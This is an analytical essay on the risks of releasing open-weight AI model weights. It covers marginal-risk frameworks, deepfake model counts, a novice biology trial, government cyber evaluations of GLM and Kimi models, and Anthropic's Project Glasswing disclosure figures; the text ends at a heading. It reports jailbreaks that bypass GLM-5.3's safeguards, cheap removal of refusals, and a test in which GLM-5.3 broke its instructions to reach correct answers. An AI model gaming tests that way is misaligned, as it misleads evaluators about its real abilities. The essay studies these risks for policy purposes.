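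OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the harmful versions of gpt-oss did not reach the threshold in either area. OpenAI released the original model and kept the harmful versions private.

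This was a far better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting refusals. It probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because the team did not give rival open models the same harmful training. But it may have understated what an attacker could eventually do with better data, more elaborate tools or the biology texts that OpenAI had left out. The test also could not prove that gpt-oss was safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that this limit of testing is especially serious for open-weight models.

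The test also compared gpt-oss with models from mid-2025. Because small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. They also object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules, and report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release.

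A developer can also delay the decision to publish a model's weights by first offering the model as a hosted service. During that period, the developer can watch for unexpected misuse and still change or withdraw the model. A hosted trial can't show what people will do once they can alter the weights, so it can supplement a test like OpenAI's but not replace it.

### Safeguards that the community shares

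Researchers openly share much of their work on lasting safeguards. O'Brien's team published its models and filtering code but withheld the text it had filtered out. Hossain's team published its testing tools. Any developer can use the code and tools on its next model, and Bengio and colleagues observe that closed companies often adopt techniques from open research. A countermeasure from the community can therefore reach models whose weights the community has never seen, but only if their developers choose to use it.

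The community can also share safety classifiers, which do the same job as the filters on closed services. Anyone can run one beside an open-weight model and adapt it to a local language or a school's rules. A business that offers an open model can use one to block customers' harmful requests, and the customers can't switch it off. Someone running the model at home can switch it off, but Casper and colleagues still think such tools can be very valuable to release with a model. Shared classifiers therefore work wherever the operator wants to prevent misuse, whatever the customers intend.

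Websites that distribute models can also remove or label altered ones, but *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 per cent of the uncensored models the study identified. Researchers are developing ways to tell from a copy's weights alone which model it descends from. This could help a site find relabelled copies of a model it has removed, but not copies on private machines.

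### Defences that work whatever the model

Bengio and colleagues describe four layers of defence: training, filters around the model, monitoring after release, and society's own ability to resist harm. Nobody can enforce the filters or monitoring on a misuser's private copy. That leaves whatever protection survives in the weights and defences that don't depend on the model.

DNA synthesis screening is one such defence. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. The checks are the same whether the customer got help from a closed model, an altered open one or a textbook. Özcan and colleagues want this screening to become more rigorous as AI makes expert knowledge easier to get. An attacker may still find a supplier that doesn't screen or a method that needs no made-to-order DNA. But tightening screening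 at one company affects every would-be attacker who orders there, including those using models that came out years ago.

Software patches have the same advantage, and Özcan and colleagues also want power grids and other essential services to meet stronger security standards.

Faked intimate images have no equivalent bottleneck, because people can make them at home from ordinary photographs. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. A hosted image generator can mark its pictures as artificial, which helps websites recognise them. But Concordia AI and Z.ai point out that users of open-weight models can remove these marks or never add them.

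Concordia AI and Z.ai say a developer should weigh four things before an open release: the model's capabilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how resilient society is. By this reasoning, a model that was unsafe to publish could become safe once DNA suppliers screen their orders reliably. They also want developers to set stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's other safeguards can reduce the risk.

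## How much open release lowers the barrier to harm

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of the safeguards that a hosted service can keep. How much extra harm follows depends on what people could already do without that model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for estimating this added risk, called marginal risk. Most of its 25 authors came from universities and non-profits, but a few worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open-weight models.

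### The six steps, applied to faked intimate images

The procedure draws on threat modelling, in which security engineers list what could go wrong before deciding what to fix. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases, and the clearer one is faked intimate images.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out. Here, individuals or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram alter pictures of public figures, or of people they know, to make them sexual.
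2. Establish how much of this happens without open models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 someone had used a Telegram bot built on older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Establish what already protects people. Social networks can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns across sites. But the older software runs on ordinary devices and has spread too widely to recall.
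4. Look for evidence that open models add something. In this case they do. Someone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once that version is online, people with no skill find it much easier to use than Photoshop. By 2024 this had already harmed real victims.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition. Nobody can withdraw the general models, many of which run on a phone or laptop. Websites can still act against versions tailored for abuse and against the pictures themselves.
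6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the old ones, and the abuse may move to smaller or encrypted platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here and that good defences would be hard to find.

The fourth step depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. Suppose a scammer succeeds 30 per cent of the time with an open-weight model, 20 per cent with a closed model whose safeguards often fail, and 5 per cent with a search engine. The open release adds 10 percentage points to the scammer's success rate if the closed model was available, and 25 if the only alternative was the search engine. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to test closed models' safeguards too, instead of assuming that they work.

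The framework alone isn't enough to decide whether a developer should release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits against the risk and covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The exception was a 2023 study by Thiel and others on child sexual abuse material. A study of spear-phishing, in which scammers tailor an email to its recipient, left out existing defences such as the spam filters in ordinary email services. A study of biological weapons showed that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but did not compare this with what anyone could find on the internet.

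Because of these gaps, nobody could say in early 2024 how much open models had added to most kinds of misuse. The gaps don't make the studies wrong or show that the risks were small. Researchers have since counted abusive images, run a laboratory trial and repeatedly tested how well models can hack, though not all of this work measures marginal risk directly.

### Counting sexual images

Some of the evidence on images is easy to find because people share altered models on public sites. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people, mostly on the site Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Ninety-six per cent of the variants targeted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

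People built the variants on Stable Diffusion and Flux, another open-weight generator. All of them let someone with no skill make pictures of one particular person, as the fourth step describes. The number of downloads doesn't show how many people were harmed, and some variants may have had innocent uses, although many showed signs of being intended for sexual images.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material and gets it removed, counted 3,440 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count includes videos made with any tool, so it doesn't measure how many came from modified open-weight models, which Casper and colleagues identify as the most common tools for making this material.

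That jump also complicates the argument that withholding one more image generator would now achieve little. The argument works for a generator that only does what older ones can, but one that makes convincing video for the first time adds a new capability.

A closed service can also be a poor baseline, as Grok showed, but its owner can at least restrict it for everyone at once. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, its users still had their copies. In July, 404 Media reported that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

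### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, much of the early argument was about information. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which using a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. They added that information might not be a major barrier anyway, since someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

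*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do hands-on laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. The tasks stood in for the steps of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (about 5 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (about 7 per cent).

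This is much better evidence than a model's score on a biology quiz, because it tests practical skill. On the main measure, the models made no significant difference. But only nine people finished in total, so the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered people or helped them a great deal.

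The models in the trial are also out of date, even compared with models anyone can download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. Nobody seems to have tested whether GLM-5.2 would help a novice in a laboratory, but the trial's null result is about an older generation of models.

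CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. This is evidence that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weaker, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so it is unclear how useful they would be.

People who can apply new knowledge but not discover it, Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", may also be more of a worry than novices. A trial with biology graduates who had never worked with viruses might show a larger effect than Hong's did, or it might show none because the graduates already knew enough. The trial would need to use a recent open-weight model with its refusals removed to be relevant to open release, since a determined person would use one.

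### Why the risk from hacking looked low in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues' second case was automated bug-finding, where they rated the marginal risk of open models as low. Attackers already had automated tools, some decades old. Nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. Closed companies could monitor their customers, but they would struggle to tell a criminal looking for bugs from a security professional doing the same. Defenders could use the same models as attackers and had better access to the systems they were protecting.

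This verdict rested on stated assumptions, as the sixth step requires. They were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Two government bodies have since measured how far open models trail closed ones, which helps show how long defenders with access to the best closed models keep their advantage.

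### How far behind the open models are

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding which earlier closed model an open one resembles, then counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the gap at 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had put it at 6 to 10 months.

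The estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst with little security knowledge could usually solve to those that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

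The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and because a model with the hacking skill may still stall if it can't sustain a long plan.

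AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open models because it didn't try to get their best performance. But the ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there may not succeed against a well-defended company. AISI also warns against applying the result to other abilities, so the gap of 4 to 7 months may not hold in biology.

Open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Lower prices help attackers who want to try many targets, although V4-Pro did not get as far as the others. AISI did not use the developers' services for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

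CAISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 also put its hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, and well below the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On a set of 285 hard security puzzles, for instance, it solved 39 per cent, against 48 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. Weeks earlier, Axios had written in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2's abilities as an agent rivalled those of both newer models.

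CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare ability, but criminals can't normally get a closed model in that state. If GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are equally skilled, and Anthropic's filters stop some of the attacks a criminal would attempt with Opus 4.6, then GLM-5.2 is more useful to the criminal. An open release can therefore still help criminals when it is four months behind in ability and only matches an older closed model.

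### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The main test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and checks how far it can get towards a working attack on each one. Kimi K3 never took full control of its target, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 bugs on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

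On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

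*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, used the result to suggest that the alarm over open models might exceed the threat. But by then Z.ai had trained a stronger model, partly by letting it practise security tasks. Z.ai was worried enough about GLM-5.3's skills to hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

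GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models at finding bugs but is well behind them at exploiting bugs, according to Z.ai's own figures. Baptista and Chen (2026) report that it scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's strongest model that only vetted organisations can use. GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

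In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had declined to release to the public in April because of its hacking skills. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), the main result was that GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56.

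Four sets of results now come from the same 41 bugs, but the testers counted different things.

| Open model | Tester | What the figure counts | Open model's result | Closed model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Share of milestones reached on the way to an exploit | 21% | 57% (Mythos Preview) |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | Bugs that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 (average of the strongest models) |
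| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, reported by Baptista and Chen | Overall ExploitBench score | 54% | 78% (Mythos 5) |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, reported by Vonk | Complete exploits, out of 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |

The figures can be compared fairly only within a row. Mythos Preview scores 57 per cent in the first row because CAISI gave credit for partial progress. In the last row, where only a finished exploit counts, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 14 per cent of attempts and GLM-5.3 in about 12 per cent. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, especially as repeated attempts on the same bug are not independent.

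Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, and chose which model to compare it with. GLM-5.3 looks nearly equal to Mythos Preview but is clearly behind the newer Mythos 5. Anthropic also reported that one of its researchers, spending less than an hour of their own time, got GLM-5.3 to turn unknown browser bugs into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Independent work by the research group Epoch AI supports this finding, with a very similar result for the Firefox browser.

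Test scores can also overstate a model's skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, but also broke its instructions. A tester who counts only correct answers will credit the model with skill it didn't use. Anthropic's researcher and Epoch AI produced attacks that worked on real browser software, and those results are harder to attribute to cheating.

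On Anthropic's second test, which used other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 fully hijacked the target in 4 per cent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. These rates are low, but an attacker can run a model many times and needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 87 per cent of the time. The true figure would be lower, because some targets are harder than others and so the attempts are not fully independent.

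In July, AISI said it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models made in April. On these tests, GLM-5.3 matched one of those jumps less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### What the safeguards added

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI wrote to sound plainly malicious. When CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without a stated bad purpose, it refused none. Its refusals seemed to depend more on how a request sounded than on what the work would produce.

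Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kapoor and colleagues had asked for this sort of comparison with closed models. However, the spies Anthropic caught in 2025 had got past Claude's refusals, so the result doesn't show that criminals can't misuse closed models.

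GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, and anyone who runs the weights can remove them. Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200. The hardware costs more. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so even compressed to one byte each, the weights alone fill 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A criminal can rent suitable machines, and a criminal group or a government can buy them. For now, the release lowers the barrier most for people who have some money and some technical skill.

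Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, and they concede that it can also benefit defenders. Their tests measure the gain to attackers much better than the gain to defenders. Defenders who can't get access to the best closed models gain a strong bug-finder, but nobody has yet counted how many bugs they have fixed with it.

### A month without a known attack

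If GLM-5.3 made hacking much easier, one would expect to see attacks. In a post on 6 October 2026 called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that they had not come. The model's weights had then been public for over a month. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Lambert's claim was that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

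Lambert thought that people who feared open weights had in effect predicted that such models would cripple computer systems on an unprecedented scale, and that they were on course to be wrong. Even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, Lambert argued, the resulting increase in attacks would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none happened if people were unlikely to connect an attack with the model. Victims may find the exploit that an attacker used, but it isn't labelled with the model that wrote it. If the attacker ran a private copy of GLM-5.3, no host has records that could show whether the model was used.

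Kapoor and colleagues point out that some people run open-weight models through specialised hosting services rather than privately, and that these services know which model each customer is using and could work with its developer to watch for misuse. An attacker who is careful about secrecy would avoid these services, so monitoring there would mostly catch careless attackers.

A month is also short compared with how long some operations can stay hidden. The fake Iranian journalists went unexposed for over a year, and a group that breaks into a network to spy on it will try to stay unnoticed for as long as it can.

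Suppose that each serious attack involving GLM-5.3 had a 10 per cent chance of being publicly traced to it within the month. With five such attacks, the chance that none was publicly traced would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. With 50, it would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent. The 10 per cent is a guess, and the calculation treats attacks as independent, although those by the same group would tend to be discovered together. Still, if these numbers are roughly right, the absence of publicly traced attacks is good evidence against a wave of serious attacks but very weak evidence against a handful.

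A large wave of attacks would also be visible without attribution, because hospitals, banks and power companies would report more break-ins. Lambert's argument is therefore stronger against the most alarming forecasts than against Fasano and colleagues, who claimed that GLM-5.3 gives attackers more capability. Their claim can be true before any attacker uses the model.

### Black October

The quiet ended later in October, when a rush of critical vulnerabilities was disclosed in widely used software, including the code-hosting system GitLab. People began to call the month "Black October", and security teams that respond to break-ins were reportedly overstretched. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier post but admits to being "nervous about it". Lambert also regrets using the word "fine" to describe what is coming,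 an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software.

A rise in disclosures is hard to interpret because researchers who find and report bugs cause it just as attackers do. Lambert takes the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working. The disclosures also don't show which models people used. Lambert and Fasano and colleagues could both cite the month's disclosures, which show that AI can now find many serious security holes and that defenders are finding them.

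The largest theft of the period is not evidence of harm from an open-weight model. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. After investigating, Binance described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, which The Jerusalem Post reported was one of Binance's own. North Korean thieves had been robbing cryptocurrency exchanges for years before GLM-5.3, so even proof that they had used it would not show that they needed it.

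Lambert also explains why a working exploit may do less damage than one might expect. To use the Firefox flaw that Epoch AI found, an attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. That takes some effort, but criminals have done it for decades. The exploit used to be the scarce part, at least for those who couldn't buy one, and GLM-5.3 makes exploits easier to get.

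Lambert's argument is weakest where it uses what happened in September to judge what would have happened in April. GLM-5.3 was released publicly after selected defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find holes in important software. If little happened after the release, one reason may be that defenders had already fixed many of the holes GLM-5.3 would have found. Attackers with Mythos Preview's weights in April would have faced software without those fixes, so a quiet September can't show that an April leak would have been harmless.

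## Giving selected defenders a head start: Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model to selected organisations instead of the public, so that they could find and fix security holes in important software before other developers built anything comparable. This programme, Project Glasswing, is the largest trial so far of trusting a small group of defenders with a capability withheld from everyone else.

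### Who got the model

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to about 50. They could scan their own code and shared open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, so most of the support was for running the model rather than for the people who would have to deal with the results.

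On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to pick 200 organisations, but Anthropic also concedes in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic wasn't ready to give them Mythos Preview because it didn't have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

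Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the selected partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla, which also tested the model, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result is more useful because it measures repairs, whereas Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities its partners had fixed.

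### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

The figures are much fuller for open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and published how many bugs had reached each stage by 22 May.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that the model found | 23,019 |
| Those that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those rated high or critical that people had checked | 1,752 |
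| Real vulnerabilities among those checked | 1,587 (91%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical among those checked | 1,094 (62%) |
| High or critical bugs reported to maintainers | 530 |
| High or critical bugs patched after a report | 75 (14% of those reported) |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They found that the model was usually right that a vulnerability existed but often overrated its severity. If the same rates hold for the unchecked bugs, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities.

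Much of the delay came before any maintainer was involved. People had checked only 28 per cent of the bugs the model rated serious, and 827 confirmed bugs were still waiting for Anthropic to report them. The 530 it had reported included about 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers preferred to get the raw findings straight away.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the small number of patches. Under coordinated disclosure, maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a bug before the finder makes it public, and most of the reports were still well within that period. Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches, since maintainers sometimes fix bugs without announcing it. But it accepted that there was also a real problem, and that even its slow pace of reporting was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

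### Six months of reports

By November, enough time had passed for the 90 days to run out on the early reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), preserves the May figures for bugs of every severity. Coopersmith points out that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to maintainers, not made public. Anthropic (2026) gives the later figures.

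| Bugs of every severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
| Bugs reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Bugs with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Bugs reported but with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of bugs patched doubled, but the number without a patch tripled. Even if all 629 patches were for bugs that Anthropic had reported by May, 967 of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later, which the 90-day period can't explain. Between the two dates, Anthropic's totals grew by about 21 reports and three patches a day. At that rate of patching, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported no more bugs.

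The true backlog is probably smaller. In November Anthropic found that many of its reports duplicated others, and it stopped counting the duplicates, along with some findings it had withdrawn. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives this as the reason three of the November totals were lower than October's. If the May total contained duplicates too, some of the apparent rise from 6 to 12 per cent comes from better counting. Nearly two thirds of the 5,087 reports went out without an independent check, so some will be false alarms that need no patch, and maintainers will decide that some real bugs aren't worth fixing.

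The table counts patches that maintainers have released, not those users have installed. Luta Security, which consults on handling bug reports, treats getting patches installed as a separate bottleneck. Anthropic and the maintainers also hold details of thousands of security holes that are still open, and those details would be very useful to anyone who stole them.

### The people who have to fix the bugs

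Anthropic could choose who searched for bugs, but not who fixed them in open-source code. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly. Working out whether a report matters can take hours or days, according to CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). Maintainers also receive reports from many other people using AI tools. The team behind the OpenSSL encryption library told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70. Some projects have nobody to read the reports. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that between 16 and 40 per cent of open-source projects have been abandoned or retired while people still use them.

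A Mythos scan of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on more than 30 billion devices, reported five vulnerabilities. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that only one was real. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a community effort after the Mythos scan found 18 vulnerabilities in curl. The oldest dated from 2001, and the security company Aisle found it with its own AI system. This is good evidence that many searchers with different tools find things that one strong model misses, although it compares a single scan with the work of many people, and none of the 18 was rated above medium severity. Anthropic's newer scanning service later found a vulnerability that the wider community had missed. It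 was one of curl's worst in a long time, and in rare conditions it would let a malicious server run code on a user's machine.

The surge in vulnerability reports wore out the people who had to respond to them. *curl summer of bliss*, on daniel.haxx.se, announced that the curl project would take no vulnerability reports in July. The project no longer had enough people to handle every report privately, so from 26 October it required people to report minor vulnerabilities on its public issue tracker, where more people could help with them. Only serious flaws stay private. Stenberg described the key maintainers as "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink", and accepted that attackers would also see the minor flaws earlier.

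Stenberg says the new problem was a high volume of good reports, since invented ones had practically disappeared since the spring. In November curl joined Anthropic's scanning service and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and another was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Many of the reports included suggested patches, and a few of these were almost exactly right, but a person usually had to work out the fix.

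### Would wider access have helped?

How much a head start helps probably depends on whether the people who get the model can change the code they scan. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sold openly and which is weaker than Mythos Preview. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while most open-source fixes have to go through volunteers and a disclosure process. The two counts cover different software and perhaps different kinds of bug, so they don't measure the effect exactly. But they suggest that being able to repair the code matters more than having the stronger model.

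People who can scan a project but can't change it mostly send its maintainers more reports to handle, and this happened among the organisations selected for Glasswing too. Two American banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, told the software company Chainguard that they had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities in open-source packages and weren't equipped to fix them. JPMorganChase was one of Glasswing's launch partners. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to thousands more such organisations, maintainers would probably have received more reports, many of them about the same bugs.

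Companies have since set up several repair schemes, which differ in who benefits first. Chainguard's coalition, Athena, gives its members repaired versions of packages before the public learns of the holes, so everyone else stays exposed for longer. The Linux Foundation's Akrites sends fixes to the original maintainers, who can release them to all users. Akrites only accepts reports that include a suggested patch. Robinson, who is also its chief technology officer, said it had received thousands of reports in its first two months and about 30 per cent were duplicates.

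Wider access would therefore have helped most if it had gone to maintainers, along with time or money to act on the results. Maintainers could apply for access to the model from the start, through a separate Anthropic programme for open source. But when curl got the November scan it had asked for, the main immediate effect was 41 more bugs to fix.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

Bruce Schneier, the security expert who co-wrote the 2017 study of how often people find the same bug, was unimpressed by the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and noted that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been fixed. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust it instead of releasing details. He also flatly denied that Mythos Preview was better than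 other models at finding vulnerabilities. One reader replied that nobody could know this without the data Anthropic was withholding, which seems right.

Anthropic withholds the details because a description of an unpatched bug would help attackers exploit it. Its policy is to wait 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. In the meantime it publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the bug from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can repeat the calculation to check whether the description has changed since the hash was published. A hash alone doesn't show that an undisclosed bug is real, and the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records.

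Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has examined this public record more thoroughly than anyone else cited here. Anthropic didn't update it between May and late August. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that the updated dashboard listed 421 patched bugs, while the detailed list showed only 202. The lists of public advisories also disagreed with one another. Some of the gap may come from bugs that maintainers had patched but Anthropic wasn't ready to reveal, though Garrity suspected careless, partly automated record-keeping.

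Of the bugs that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings. Any count of serious bugs based on Claude's own ratings, including the figure of 6,202, is therefore probably much too high. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90 per cent of the checked findings were real, because the list had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This evidence is weaker because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the description, as the edited version needs a new hash.

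In 18 cases, someone had patched the bug before Anthropic told the maintainer about it. Garrity expects this to happen more often as unreported findings get older. Each case is a small point in favour of the wider community, which found and fixed the bug without Anthropic's report.

Anthropic has a good reason to keep individual bugs secret, but it doesn't apply to totals. The partners could say how many of their 10,000 serious vulnerabilities they have fixed, and how long it took, without identifying any of them. Publishing these figures would resolve much of Schneier's complaint and show whether the selected companies repair their own software as quickly as Anthropic assumes.

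### How long the head start lasted

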